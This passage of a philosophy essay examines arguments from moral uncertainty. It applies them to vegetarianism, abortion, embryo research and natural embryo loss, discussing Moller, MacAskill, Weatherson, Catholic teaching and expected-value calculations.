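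However, a vegetarian diet may not cost more. Cato Unbound's *Carnivory as Conformity* (2020) cites a peer-reviewed study in which a vegetarian diet cost $740 less per year than one with meat. MacAskill and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that vegetarian diets may typically be cheaper, but point out that a vegetarian has fewer options than someone who eats whatever is cheapest, which will probably sometimes be meat.

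This is true, but it does little to justify Harry's choice to order meat. He would be ordering it because he likes it, not because it is cheap, and he has no plan to donate the difference. If he saved $740 a year by giving up meat and donated it, he would reach GiveWell's figure in less than four and a half years. MacAskill and colleagues compare three options: eating meat, eating vegetarian food, and eating the cheapest food while donating the savings. They judge that if there is a duty to donate, eating meat in the ordinary way is a significant wrong whether or not animals matter.

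### Mixed diets and plants

In *Is a vegetarian diet morally safe?*, Bobier (2022) argues that the choice between meat and vegetables leaves out a third option. Growing crops also harms animals, because farmers poison pests, clear land, and kill animals when they till and harvest. Bobier cites a campaign in Myanmar in which people killed around 2.6 million rats in three months to protect rice crops. If animals matter a great deal, a vegetarian diet may also be wrong, though less so than an ordinary diet with meat, since farmers grow crops to feed livestock too.

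Bobier suggests that a diet of plants and some unusual animal protein might do the least harm. He draws on a group of positions that the philosopher Andy Lamey calls "new omnivorism", whose defenders think that protecting animals is a reason to eat some of them. They suggest foods such as roadkill, meat discarded by restaurants, oysters, insects and lab-grown meat. Stephen Davis proposes eating large grazing animals because pasture needs less tilling than cropland. He estimated that his diet would cause about 1.35 billion animal deaths a year, compared with 8 billion in animal farming in 2000.

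Critics had already answered several of these proposals. Lamey argues that eating scavenged meat might not reduce the total number of deaths, and Cheryl Abbate objects that eating roadkill is disrespectful to animals. Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe think people should avoid eating insects because nobody knows whether they feel pain. *Critique of What Would the Virtuous Person Eat?*, a reply to an earlier paper by Bobier, claims that insects and oysters do feel pain because they have nervous systems, which plants lack. Bob Fischer and Lamey find it almost impossible to estimate how much harm crop farming does, and suggest that crop farming might one day kill very few animals.

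Bobier answers that since nobody knows which diet does least harm, a person may choose either a vegetarian diet or a mixed one. He then argues that uncertainty about plants' moral status favours the mixed diet. In one experiment, a *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched, stopped folding them after researchers repeatedly dropped it. In another, plants produced more chemical defences after exposure to the vibrations of chewing caterpillars, but not after exposure to other vibrations. Some researchers interpret such results as signs of learning or even sentience. Bobier thinks that if plants might have some moral status, perhaps like that of insects, people have a reason to eat fewer of them.

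Lincoln Taiz and colleagues reply that other researchers could not replicate some of the experiments, and that plants cannot be conscious because they lack a brain and nervous system. Lamey argues that the mimosa's behaviour is probably a mechanical response to touch. Bobier acknowledges these criticisms but says disagreement about plants is enough for his argument, because advocates of vegetarianism also appeal to disagreement about animals.

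Disagreement does not make the two doubts equally strong, however. Bobier himself notes that most people agree farm animals are sentient, whereas it is doubtful both whether plants are sentient and whether their kind of sentience would matter. If Harry thinks there is a 2% chance that plants are sentient and a 50% chance that their sentience would matter, his credence that they matter is only 1%. The possible wrong is also small if plants have no more status than insects. Replacing plants with insects would then make little sense as a precaution, since the insects need food too.

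In a post for the academic publisher Palgrave, a philosopher who believes that plants are sentient says people often reply that vegetarians still kill fewer sentient beings. Because livestock eat plants, this reply counts against eating ordinary meat, but not against eating roadkill, which requires no extra crops.

Bobier's objection is strongest against the dominance argument, which needs a diet that is certainly permissible. The expected-value test can compare two risky diets, and it may well favour adding oysters or roadkill to a vegetable diet. Harry still has no excuse for ordering a steak, because Bobier also considers the traditional diet seriously wrong if animals have high moral status.

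### Comparing wrongs across moral theories

All the examples so far put different moral views on one scale. A wrong of 100 on one view and a pleasure of 2 on another can go into the same sum only if both are in the same units. Moral theories do not come with common units, and the choice of scale can decide the result.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example. On a view they call Ordinary Morality, a unit of animal welfare has one ten-thousandth of the value of a unit of human welfare. On another view, the two are equal. Someone could arrive at equality either by raising the value of animal welfare to the human level or by lowering the value of human welfare to the animal level, and the choice affects how much is at stake compared with Ordinary Morality.

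In the example, Harry gains 0.01 units of human welfare from enjoying chicken and 0.001 from enjoying vegetables. Eating chicken reduces animal welfare by 1 unit. The choice-worthiness of his options is as follows.

| Option | Ordinary Morality | Equality, animals raised | Equality, humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

The figure of 99, for example, is 0.01 × 10,000 for the pleasure, minus 1 for the chicken. If Harry divides his credence between Ordinary Morality and the version of equality that raises animals, he should abstain if his credence in equality exceeds about 0.9%. With the version that lowers humans instead, he should eat the chicken unless that credence exceeds about 98.9%. The argument for vegetarianism therefore depends on the first comparison, or something close to it.

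That assumption seems natural for most people who have doubts about meat. Harry is confident that human pain is important and wonders only whether a chicken's pain matters in the same way. Tarsney's general approach supports this kind of reasoning, because he thinks people should compare theories by their content, including each theory's explanation of why things have value. MacAskill and colleagues are more permissive. They regard the two versions of equality as different theories and think a person could reasonably have some credence in either.

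Harry could also have some credence in both versions. If he gives each 5% and Ordinary Morality 90%, the chicken scores about −406 and the vegetarian meal about 9.5. The higher-stakes version almost entirely determines the result. MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that this will generally happen, but in a note to the 2019 article he says it still depends on the credences. If Harry's credence in the higher-stakes version were tiny, he would have reason to distrust the calculation.

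Lockhart proposes a different solution, the principle of equity among moral theories. Under this principle, people treat the gap between the best and worst options in a given choice as the same size on every theory. Sepielli objects that some theories have more at stake in a choice than others. If Harry has only two options and counts his pleasure as a reason, the principle makes a slightly worse dinner as important on one view as a grave wrong on the other. It then implies that he should follow the more probable view and eat the meat.

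The principle's recommendation can also change when an irrelevant option is added, as Sepielli (2013) points out in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*. Suppose Harry could also steal another diner's wallet, but has no intention of doing so. On the view that animals do not matter, theft is so much worse than either dinner that the gap between the two dinners shrinks to almost nothing on the common scale. On the view that eating meat is a very grave wrong, worse than theft, the gap stays the same. The principle may now favor the vegetarian dish, although nothing about either dinner has changed. Sepielli also objects that the principle can assign inconsistent moral values, can recommend actions that are worse than an available alternative, and is arbitrary.

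### Tiny credences in enormous wrongs

Even with a common scale, the test lets a very small credence outweigh everything else if the possible wrong is large enough. Suppose Harry has a credence of one in a million in a view on which eating lentils is a wrong of size ten billion. The expected wrong is 10,000, a thousand times that of eating meat in the first example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as a general problem for moral decisions under uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues call it "fanaticism." They set it aside when they discuss meat by assuming that nobody in their examples has a tiny credence in a view with such high stakes.

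The 80,000 Hours post also appeared on an Oxford ethics blog, where readers compared its argument to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. One reader replied that a person could equally imagine that the Devil had overthrown God and would punish believers. Extreme possibilities can support opposite choices, so a rule based on them may give no stable guidance.

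Another commenter defended the argument by pointing to ordinary precautions. People buy life insurance and spend heavily on nuclear reactor safety to guard against risks of less than 1%, and nobody thinks this is absurd. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that eating animals is seriously wrong below 1%. A third commenter noticed that the post switches between claiming that there is a "reasonable chance" of a serious wrong and claiming that one should not be certain there is none. A parent driving slowly to school cannot be certain that they won't hit anyone, but this is no reason to stay at home.

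Tarsney suggests that some credences are too small to matter in practice. A person may be unable to rule out that torturing babies is obligatory, but her credence in this is so close to zero that any reasons it gives her are extremely weak. This is a sensible way to treat most bizarre moral claims, but it works only if the stakes are limited, because a large enough wrong can make even a tiny credence matter. Anyone who wants to ignore such credences therefore needs either a limit on the stakes or a threshold below which credences don't count. A threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, like the one in Guerrero's weaker rule.

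The argument in Harry's case does not need extreme numbers. If the wrong of eating meat is 100 and the pleasure is 2, he should abstain when his credence that eating meat is wrong is above 2%, and many people who have thought about factory farming have a higher credence than that. The risk of relying on extreme numbers is greater for beings that almost nobody believes matter, such as plants and bacteria. An argument that protects them by combining a tiny credence with an enormous wrong could be used to protect anything.

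## Applying the argument to abortion

Many people think that fetuses have a right to life, but almost nobody thinks that plants or bacteria do. A moral risk argument about abortion therefore doesn't have to rely on tiny credences and enormous stakes. Moller addresses his argument to people who have considered and rejected the arguments against abortion, and who may feel that they have nothing more to decide. He replies that they take a risk if they act on their objections, because an argument can seem to fail when it is sound. He argues first that people can easily be mistaken about abortion, and then that the possibility of a mistake should affect what they do.

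### The Deprivation Argument

Moller uses an argument from the philosopher Don Marquis to show how a mistake could happen. In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) assumes that killing an ordinary adult is wrong and asks why. His answer is that the victim loses all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of their life. This would explain why killing is among the worst crimes, and why people dying of cancer consider an early death a great loss. It would also explain why killing a baby is wrong, although a baby can't yet reason or plan.

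A typical fetus has a future of this kind too, so Marquis concludes that abortion is, with rare exceptions, in the same moral category as killing an innocent adult. He leaves aside hard cases such as pregnancy after rape.

Moller's version, the Deprivation Argument, has two premises. Killing someone is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and killing a fetus deprives it of a future about as valuable as the one a murder victim loses. If both premises are true, killing a fetus is deeply wrong.

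Marquis's account of killing doesn't require the victim to be human, and he accepts that killing some other mammals may be seriously wrong if their futures are enough like ours. He does not say how alike they would have to be. A diner who gives his account some credence therefore takes a moral risk by eating pork. The risk is probably smaller than the one she would take by having an abortion, because a fetus, unlike a pig, has an ordinary human future ahead of it.

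Marquis also compares his reasoning to what he considers the best argument against hurting animals for no good reason. In that argument, hurting a person is wrong because it causes suffering, so hurting an animal, which also causes suffering, is wrong whether or not the animal is a person. Marquis thinks anyone who accepts this pattern of reasoning about pain should accept it about killing. The comparison is limited because an animal in pain is suffering now, while a fetus loses a future only if it is the same individual as the child who would have lived it.

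### Two objections and how far to trust them

Some critics deny that a fetus is the same individual as the later child. On psychological theories of personal identity, people remain the same individuals over time because of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental connections. No such chain links an early fetus to a ten-year-old child. If these theories are right, the fetus is an organism that exists before the child does, and killing it does not deprive it of the child's life. In a reply to Marquis, Peter McInerney compares a fetus to a human cell that might be stimulated to develop into a clone. He argues that neither has a personal future yet, only the potential to develop one.

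This objection looks strongest early in pregnancy, and Moller notes that nearly 90% of abortions take place in the first trimester. But the objection relies on a disputed theory. Animalists hold that each person is a living organism and remains the same individual as long as that organism survives. If they are right, every adult was once a fetus, and a fetus that dies loses the life it would have had.

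Another objection is that even if the fetus loses a valuable future, the woman need not keep it alive. In Judith Thomson's example, a person wakes to find that kidnappers have connected her body to a violinist, who will die if she disconnects him. Many people feel that she may disconnect him even though he is innocent, because he has no claim to her help. Perhaps a fetus also has no claim to the woman's help.

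Moller doubts that Thomson's example can settle the matter, because small changes to a case can reverse people's reactions. He adapts an example from Peter Unger in which a man has put his life savings into a Persian carpet. In a remote place, the man meets a stranger who will bleed to death unless the carpet is used to stop the bleeding. People overwhelmingly think that he must give it up. One explanation is that people feel free to refuse when someone forces them into a stranger's separate problem, but not when they seem to share an emergency with the stranger. To apply Thomson's example to abortion, one would have to know which kind of case pregnancy resembles and whether the difference matters morally.

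However, the owner of the carpet gives up property rather than the use of his body, which may be why people judge the cases differently. Moller mentions control over one's body as one of several complications. He needs to show only that nobody should be very confident that Thomson's objection succeeds, not that it fails.

Moller's main evidence is that people find this kind of reasoning difficult. They change their minds about such questions, and each philosopher thinks that many intelligent colleagues have got them wrong. He gives the analogy of a husband who stakes everything on one company's shares because of complicated calculations. His wife shows him arguments that the price will fall, and he thinks he can refute them. The husband may be entitled to keep his opinion, but he should admit a significant chance that he has made a mistake.

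Moller never says how likely it is that abortion is wrong. The chance could be smaller than a person would expect from their doubts about each objection, because the Deprivation Argument fails if either objection succeeds. Suppose a woman is 70% confident in the identity objection and 70% confident in Thomson's, and treats them as independent. The chance that both fail is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. She should also allow for flaws in the argument that neither objection identifies, which lower the figure, and for other arguments against abortion, which raise it. Moller acknowledges that a full assessment would have to cover every such argument.

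Moller thinks we can talk of moral mistakes without assuming that there are objective moral facts. People who deny such facts still have to describe what happens when someone comes to see her past conduct as wrong. They might say that her conduct conflicted with her own deepest values. Most people would be troubled to learn that they were being cruel by their own standards, so they would have reason to worry about moral risk on this view too.

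### Why the risk gives a reason to act

A person might admit that she could be wrong and still think her doubts make no practical difference. Moller finds this view in the political philosophy of Simon May, who holds that the mere possibility of error gives a political agent no reason to change her position, and that she needs independent reasons showing that she is wrong. Moller answers with two cases.

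Frank is the dean of a medical school and must choose between two plans for some important research. Plan A would involve slightly less paperwork than plan B. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure that plan B is permissible. Six think that plan A is permissible too, but four believe it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank trusts the committee and has no time to study the question himself. He chooses plan A to avoid the extra paperwork.

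Frank's decision looks reckless, even though plan A is probably permissible. But he relies on other people's opinions without knowing their reasons, so Moller adds a case in which someone works through the moral question herself.

Sally has a temporary condition that will cause any child she conceives now to be severely disabled, although the child's life would still be worth living. If she waits a month, she will conceive a healthy child, but conceiving now would be slightly more convenient. She reasons that conceiving now would harm nobody, because if she waited, the child would come from a different egg and sperm, and the disabled child would never exist. She knows that some moral theories condemn her choice on other grounds, and thinks they are only slightly more likely to be mistaken than correct. Although conceiving now is probably deeply wrong if those theories are correct, she goes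 ahead.

Many readers will accept one of the theories Sally doubts, so they will think she acts wrongly whatever she believes. Moller asks them to set this reaction aside and judge her from her own point of view. He thinks she is still open to criticism because she took a large risk of serious wrongdoing for a small convenience.

In both cases the chance of serious wrongdoing is around 40% or higher, and avoiding it requires almost no sacrifice. The cases count against the view that people may always ignore moral risk, but they don't show how much a smaller risk should matter when avoiding it is burdensome, as it is in pregnancy. *How should we respond to moral risk?* (2013), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, also notes the irony that Moller argues that reactions to thought experiments are a poor basis for confidence, and then relies on reactions to Frank and Sally.

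Moller also appeals to regret. Someone who believes only pleasure has value might have an affair, come to value loyalty years later, and regret what he did. He was taking a moral risk, even if he couldn't see it. Moller infers that people have a reason now to avoid mistakes they may later recognise. But a person can also regret a sacrifice she made for a principle she no longer accepts, so the possibility of regret doesn't always favour caution.

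He also rejects the opposite extreme, that people must never take a moral risk. They would then have to ruin their lives to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial wrong, and whenever there were moral arguments both for and against an act, nothing they could do would be permissible.

### Five factors

Moller's own view is that people have a reason to avoid moral risk, and that its strength varies from case to case. He lists five factors that affect it, without claiming that the list is complete:

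1. how likely it is that the act is wrong
2. how wrong it would be
3. what it would cost the person not to do it
4. how far she is responsible for facing the choice
5. whether not doing it would also involve moral risk

Four of these correspond to terms in the test for Harry, under which he should abstain when *pW* > *c* + *qG*. Likelihood corresponds to *p*, gravity to *W*, the cost of abstaining to *c*, and the moral risk in abstaining to *qG*. But Moller does not propose a formula. He warns against treating likelihood and gravity as precise quantities, and leaves open whether doubling the likelihood of wrongdoing would double the strength of the reason to abstain. Danaher thinks the likelihood will be especially hard to estimate, and doubts that polling ethical experts would be a particularly good method.

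The formula leaves out responsibility. Moller thinks a person who has brought a hard choice on herself must give up more to avoid wrongdoing than someone whom a third party has forced into it. On this view, moral risk would give a woman who is pregnant because of rape a weaker reason to continue the pregnancy than it gives a woman who knowingly risked pregnancy. Moller says little more about responsibility, and it is unclear how to apply this factor to a woman whose contraception failed.

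Moller argues that if moral risk makes abortion harder to justify, men also have a stronger reason to avoid causing unintended pregnancies, and should make greater sacrifices to do so, such as giving up risky sex or having a vasectomy. He also thinks men generally have an obligation to support, financially and in other ways, women who are reluctant to end such pregnancies.

### Where the risks fall

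Moller thinks that on most controversial moral questions, people take roughly equal risks whatever they do. Ending the life of a dying infant may be wrong, but letting it suffer horribly until it dies may be wrong too. He sees a similar balance in the debates about capital punishment and income redistribution. Appealing to caution helps little in such cases, because neither side is clearly the cautious one.

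Eating meat is different, because he sees no moral risk in avoiding it. A person can reduce her moral risk by giving up some pleasure. The moral risk in abortion seems similarly one-sided. There are serious arguments that abortion is wrong but hardly any that it is morally required, since such a requirement would imply that giving birth is generally wrong.

Moller allows that continuing a pregnancy might be wrong in exceptional cases, such as if another child would cause others in the community to starve or if the child's life would not be worth living. Even then, he thinks the moral risks of continuing and of aborting would be comparable only if continuing might be about as wrong as killing an innocent person. He treats the ordinary demands of pregnancy and parenthood as burdens on the woman rather than moral risks, because he thinks they at most permit her to have an abortion and don't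 require it.

Moller concludes that moral risk gives most people a moral reason to avoid abortion, "probably not a weak one", but that other considerations can outweigh it. He thinks the strength of this reason depends on each person's circumstances, so conservatives are mistaken to claim that risk rules out abortion in general. He also rejects Ted Lockhart's claim that having an abortion would be irrational. If a woman thinks that abortion is probably permissible and has strong personal reasons for it, Moller argues, it could well be what she has most reason to do, all things considered.

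### Isobel and the value of creating lives

MacAskill and colleagues first present Isobel's choice in a way that supports a stronger conclusion than Moller's. They assume that she would certainly do nothing wrong by continuing the pregnancy and giving the child up for adoption. Continuing then carries no moral risk, so under the expected-value test she should continue when *pW* > *c*.

The result depends on how large Isobel's burden is compared with the possible wrong. Harry's threshold for abstaining was a credence of 2%, because his pleasure was 2 and the possible wrong was 100. If Isobel's burden and the wrong she risks are both 500 times as large, at 1,000 and 50,000, her threshold is also 2%. If the wrong is only 5,000, her threshold rises to 20%. Since she thinks it unlikely that the fetus has a right to life, her credence could easily be below 20%.

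MacAskill and colleagues argue that this description leaves out moral reasons against having a child. Some people think the world is overpopulated. On environmentalist or strong animal-welfare views, having a child may be wrong because of the harm an additional person typically does. On critical-level views, it is bad to create someone whose life will fall below the critical level. Anti-natalists think having a child is almost always wrong, because the bad things in life outweigh the good. Isobel should have some credence in each of these views.

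Anti-natalists accept the implication that Moller treats as absurd. His point about comparable wrongs still has some force, because someone can think the world is overpopulated without thinking that having one child is as bad as killing a person. But on the expected-value test, a lesser wrong can count as much as a greater one if it is more likely. For example, a 50% chance of a wrong of size 1,000 counts the same as a 1% chance of a wrong of size 50,000.

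The total view holds that it is good to create a person who will have a happy life, which gives Isobel another reason to continue her pregnancy. This reason would remain even if the identity objection succeeded, because it does not depend on whether the fetus is already the same individual as the later child. But it would also be a reason to conceive as many happy children as possible, and many people doubt they have such a reason. The reason is weaker if Isobel would otherwise have another child later.

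The total view therefore weakens Harry's reason to avoid meat from happy animals and strengthens Isobel's reason to continue her pregnancy. A view with a high critical level has the opposite effects. Two people with the same doubts about the moral status of pigs and fetuses could still reach different conclusions because they disagree about the value of creating lives.

Duties to help the poor complicate Isobel's choice further. Pregnancy and adoption take time and money that she could use to help others. Someone who supports abortion rights and accepts Peter Singer's demanding view of these duties might even think that she ought to have the abortion. MacAskill and colleagues add that the answer depends heavily on how one compares moral theories. They suppose that, under Ordinary Morality, killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad might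 mean that letting die is much worse than people think, or that killing is much less bad.

Suppose Isobel has 10% credence that the fetus has a right to life and 12% credence that killing and letting die are equally bad. Suppose too that continuing the pregnancy would use up resources she would otherwise use to save one stranger. On Ordinary Morality, killing is a wrong of 1,000 and letting die is a wrong of 1. Leaving aside her own burden, the expected wrongs are as follows.

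| If killing and letting die are equally bad | Abortion | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Both are wrongs of 1,000 | 100 | about 121 |
| Both are wrongs of 1 | about 88 | 1 |

In the first row, continuing the pregnancy carries the greater moral risk, mainly because of the 12% chance that failing to save the stranger is as bad as killing. In the second row, abortion carries far more risk. The first result matters only if Isobel would use the resources to save someone. It would also count against almost any expensive choice she could make, so it is a weak argument about abortion in particular.

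### The exact form of the parallel objection

Weatherson rejects both arguments from moral risk, but he sets out their common structure with particular care. He imagines two women who have studied the relevant questions. Martha would rather have steak than tofu, and is almost sure that eating it is permissible. Agnes is twelve weeks pregnant, wants an abortion, and is almost sure that having one is permissible. Weatherson stipulates that both are right. Each is also certain that her other option is permissible, and would take it only as a hedge against being wrong. If either woman does something wrong by choosing what she prefers, it can only be because she is taking a risk. The argument about each of them runs as follows:

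1. Eating the steak, or having the abortion, might be wrong.
2. Eating the tofu, or continuing the pregnancy, is certainly permissible.
3. Some principle connects the possibility of wrongdoing with what a person should do.
4. So Martha should not eat the steak, and Agnes should not have the abortion.

If the principle mentions only a risky option and a safe one, it applies to both women or to neither. Agnes could still deny the second premise. Weatherson considers whether she has a duty to herself not to make her life much worse without sufficient reason, in which case continuing the pregnancy could be wrong. He does not find this very convincing, because it seems odd to call people immoral for making heroic sacrifices.

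Someone who accepts the argument about Martha could instead use a principle that takes account of factors like Moller's. The parallel objection can allow for this. Put carefully, the objection is that anyone who thinks moral risk counts against eating animals must think it counts equally against abortion, unless the two cases differ in something that affects how much moral risk counts, such as the likelihood of wrongdoing or the burden of avoiding it. People who cite such differences must also consider the ones that count against them. A vegetarian who points out that giving up meat is a much smaller burden than continuing a pregnancy should also ask whether a fetus is more likely than a pig to have a right to life.

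Caution would burden Isobel much more than Harry, a relevant difference that the choice of example can hide. The 80,000 Hours post about moral uncertainty considers abortion "for reasons of convenience", which makes the burden sound almost as small as Harry's.

Critics can use the objection only to demand consistency, which leaves open whether abortion or eating meat is wrong. They can also use it as a reductio of the argument about meat, by adding the premise that the conclusion about abortion is false. Guerrero reasons similarly when he rejects the expected-value reading of his own rule partly because of what it would imply about abortion. The hostile listeners Moller remembers from his talks on abortion may have been doing the same, or they may just have disliked the conclusion. We can't tell which from his anecdote or from his evidence that philosophers lean left, which comes from a poll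 of one philosophy blog's readers and surveys of academics' political donations.

To use abortion as a reductio, the critic must be confident that a woman with Agnes's doubts has no reason to hold back, or at least no decisive one. Confidence that abortion is permissible is not enough. Agnes's abortion is permissible by stipulation, but the argument from risk still applies to her because she cannot be certain of this. If the critic denies only that the reason is decisive, he has not refuted Moller, who agrees with him.

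## Applying the argument to embryos

### The Catholic argument from doubt

Moller traces the idea of moral risk to Catholic tradition and cites the *Declaration on Procured Abortion*. The Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith issued it in 1974, more than thirty years before Guerrero published his rule about killing. The declaration concludes that, for someone who doubts whether an embryo is already a person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder."

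Catholics believe that God gives each person a soul, but theologians have long disagreed about when. The Congregation leaves this question open in a footnote, noting that some theologians say at the first instant and others not before the embryo implants in the womb. It gives two reasons for condemning abortion on either view. The first does not depend on risk: even an embryo without a soul would be a human life preparing to receive one. The second is an argument from risk. If it is probable that the soul is present, which nobody can disprove, anyone who kills the embryo accepts the risk of killing a person.

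Pope John Paul II repeated this argument in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995). So much is at stake, he writes, that "the mere probability that a human person is involved would suffice" to justify prohibiting any intervention aimed at killing an embryo. He condemns both abortion and experiments that kill embryos, even if the experiments would help other people.

The Church is certain that killing embryos is wrong, but has avoided declaring them persons. Żuradzki (2014), in *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation*, thinks the argument from risk explains how it can hold both positions. The argument is that if people can't rule out that an embryo has full moral status, and have no decisive reason to destroy it, they should act as if it had that status. It doesn't require a belief in souls, and Żuradzki compares it to Peter Singer's suggestion that people should give a pig "the benefit of the doubt"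 and not eat it.

Żuradzki takes the Vatican's argument to cover any probability, however small. The Catholic rules for acting in doubt suggest a narrower reading. From the late sixteenth century, moral theologians argued about when someone unsure whether a moral law applies to him may act as if it doesn't. Probabilists allowed this if he had good reasons or respected authorities on his side, even if the case that the law applied was stronger. Aequiprobabilists required the two cases to be about equally strong, and probabiliorists required the case that it didn't apply to be stronger. When another person's life might be at stake, even probabilists generally said that one must take the safer course.

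In this tradition, a "probable" opinion is one with serious support, so the Vatican's argument may not extend to every remote possibility. *Individuality, Personal Identity, and the Moral Status of the Preembryo* replies to an essay by the theologian Mark Johnson, who uses the word in something like this sense. He thinks it probable that an early embryo is a human being because it is an individual living organism of the human species. He concludes that nobody can justify an action under any of the three sets of rules by claiming that the embryo becomes human later.

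Doubt about the soul has not always made Catholic teaching stricter. In the Middle Ages, when most theologians thought the soul arrived some weeks after conception, some judged early abortions more leniently. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith acknowledges this, but says nobody denied that early abortion was gravely wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Abortion*, the Church for several centuries condemned early abortion more as a sexual sin than as killing. Both accounts can be true, but the Church's reason for condemning early abortion has changed.

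The modern Catholic rule is also much stricter than Moller's. The Congregation accepts that refusing an abortion can endanger a woman's health or even her life, but holds that this never gives anyone the right to kill. Moller would weigh these dangers against the risk of killing a person, while the Catholic rule forbids abortion regardless of them once there is a serious chance that the victim is a person.

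### The hunter and the bush

People often illustrate the Catholic argument with a story about a hunter who sees something move behind a bush and can't tell whether it is a deer or a person. He should not shoot until he finds out, and if he kills somebody, he can't excuse himself by saying a deer was more likely. Similarly, the argument goes, people who don't know whether an embryo is a person should not destroy it.

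The hunter can easily settle his doubt by waiting, calling out or walking round the bush. A scientist can examine an embryo for as long as she likes and still not know whether it has a soul or a right to life, so if she must wait until she knows, she may wait forever. Hunters also accept some risk. Nobody thinks a hunter must spare a deer in plain view because there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is a man in a costume. The story therefore supports caution when there is a serious chance of killing a person, but not whenever there is any chance.

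Caution can also mean acting carefully rather than not acting. In *Implications of moral uncertainty*, King says that he would open a swinging door at a day-care centre more carefully if there might be a child behind it. He would still go through the door, but a scientist can't destroy an embryo carefully enough to remove the risk of doing wrong.

Moller points out that no fact about what a fetus is can settle by itself whether killing it is wrong, which also weakens the comparison with the hunter. The hunter knows that he must not shoot people and lacks only a fact about what is behind the bush. But Singer and Michael Tooley deny that being human is enough to give a being the rights of a person, so learning that an embryo was human would not persuade them to spare it.

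Moller's objection has less force against Catholics who share the Church's moral views. If a woman is sure it is wrong to kill any innocent being with a soul, and unsure only whether an embryo has one, her doubt is much like the hunter's. But if she is unsure about the moral principle itself, the story can't show that she should be cautious, because the hunter has no such doubt. Weatherson, who thinks only factual doubts call for this kind of caution, could agree that the hunter should not shoot and still see no reason for her to be cautious.

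### Embryos that nobody has to carry

In fertility treatment, doctors often fertilise several eggs, transfer one or two embryos to the womb and freeze the rest. Suppose a couple have all the children they want and four frozen embryos left. They can keep the embryos in storage, have the clinic discard them, or donate them to another couple or to research. Keeping them frozen doesn't require anyone to become pregnant.

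Embryos are a harder case than abortion for some vegetarians. A person who gives up meat out of caution may say that Isobel's case is different because continuing a pregnancy is a heavy burden. But the couple would bear no such burden if they left their embryos in the freezer. If moral risk is a reason not to eat a pig, it seems to be a reason not to destroy the embryos too.

An embryo in storage has little of what makes life valuable. To have a future, it needs a woman who is willing to carry it, and there may not be one. If it would otherwise be discarded, research may deprive it of very little. But if embryos have the full moral status of persons, that may not be enough to justify the research, since it is wrong for doctors to kill a dying patient for her organs even if she has only an hour to live.

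Scientists who create embryos for research can't say that the embryos would have died anyway. Harman (2007), in *How Is the Ethics of Stem Cell Research Different from the Ethics of Abortion?*, argues that someone can consistently accept abortion and reject this research, even though an embryo is less developed than a fetus and the research might save lives. She claims that if embryos and fetuses have the full moral status of persons, abortion is permissible but creating embryos in order to destroy them for their cells is not. She reaches the same conclusion if she assumes that they have at least some moral status.

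Harman doesn't think that moral doubts of this kind affect what a person ought to do. But someone who thinks they do can combine her conclusion with their own uncertainty. They may see little moral risk in abortion, because they think it would be permissible even if fetuses had full moral status, but a substantial risk in creating embryos for research.

Oddie (1994) applies an expected-value test to embryo research in *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation*. He introduces the test with an example in which your pet monkey is seriously ill, and you can either cure it, leaving it in some pain for the rest of its life, or kill it painlessly. You think there is a two-thirds chance that killing it is as serious as killing a human infant, and a one-third chance that it is no worse than killing a cockroach. If killing an infant is a loss of 900 and killing a cockroach is a loss of 0,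 killing the monkey has an expected loss of 600.

Oddie concludes that only very great benefits could justify experiments on embryos. The benefits would have to be of the same order of value as those that would justify comparable experiments on people without their consent. This is plausible for someone whose credence in full moral status is 50%, since they should count destroying an embryo as half as bad as killing a person. At a credence of 1%, the expected loss is a hundredth of the loss from killing a person, and much smaller benefits could outweigh it.

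Scientists study embryos to improve fertility treatment, understand miscarriage and develop treatments using stem cells, which can grow into other kinds of tissue. The benefits can be considerable, and they are much better reasons than Harry's for eating meat. Under Guerrero's rule, a scientist who sincerely believes she has a decisive moral reason to destroy an embryo is not to blame for doing so. Harry can't claim to have such a reason for eating meat. But most scientists would not think the same research gave them a decisive reason to kill an unwilling adult, so the scientist's excuse depends partly on her thinking that embryos probably matter less than adults.

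Reproductive freedom counts on the same side. A couple who wanted to avoid spare embryos could ask their doctors to fertilise only as many eggs as they planned to use. If the treatment failed, the woman might need more hormone injections and another egg collection, so caution can still burden her body, though much less than a pregnancy would.

Some people hope to settle such questions without deciding whether embryos are persons. In 1994, a panel advised the US National Institutes of Health on which kinds of embryo research deserved federal funding, including work on embryos created for research. CBHD's *Abortion, Bioethics, and Personhood*, an essay from a Christian bioethics centre, uses the panel as an example of bioethicists trying to remain neutral about personhood, and argues that the attempt fails. The argument from risk doesn't require deciding whether embryos are persons, but it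 isn't neutral either, because its result depends on how likely one thinks embryos are to be persons.

Żuradzki thinks uncertainty about a being's moral status is sometimes a reason for caution but can't justify banning embryo research or fertility treatment. He observes that most European states treat embryos as having some value that other goods can outweigh. When he wrote, most allowed research on leftover embryos, while a few, including Belgium, Sweden and the UK, also allowed scientists to create embryos for research. Austria, Ireland and Poland banned the research but still accepted the loss of embryos in fertility treatment.

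### Natural embryo loss

If embryos might have full moral status, their deaths from natural causes might matter a great deal too. Many embryos die within days of conception, before the woman knows she is pregnant. In "The Scourge" (2008), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that anyone who gives embryos the same status as adults should regard these deaths as one of the greatest problems facing humanity. He estimates that a mother of three has probably also lost about five embryos, and that preventing even 5% of such deaths would save more lives than a cure for cancer. Żuradzki estimates that 50–80% of embryos die naturally, which amounts to more than 200 million deaths a year.

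Later estimates are lower. The Cambridge researcher Gavin Jarvis argued in 2016 that figures of 70% or more were exaggerated, and that about 40–60% of embryos may die between fertilisation and birth. With roughly 130 million births a year, and leaving aside induced abortions, that range implies between about 87 million and 195 million natural deaths a year.

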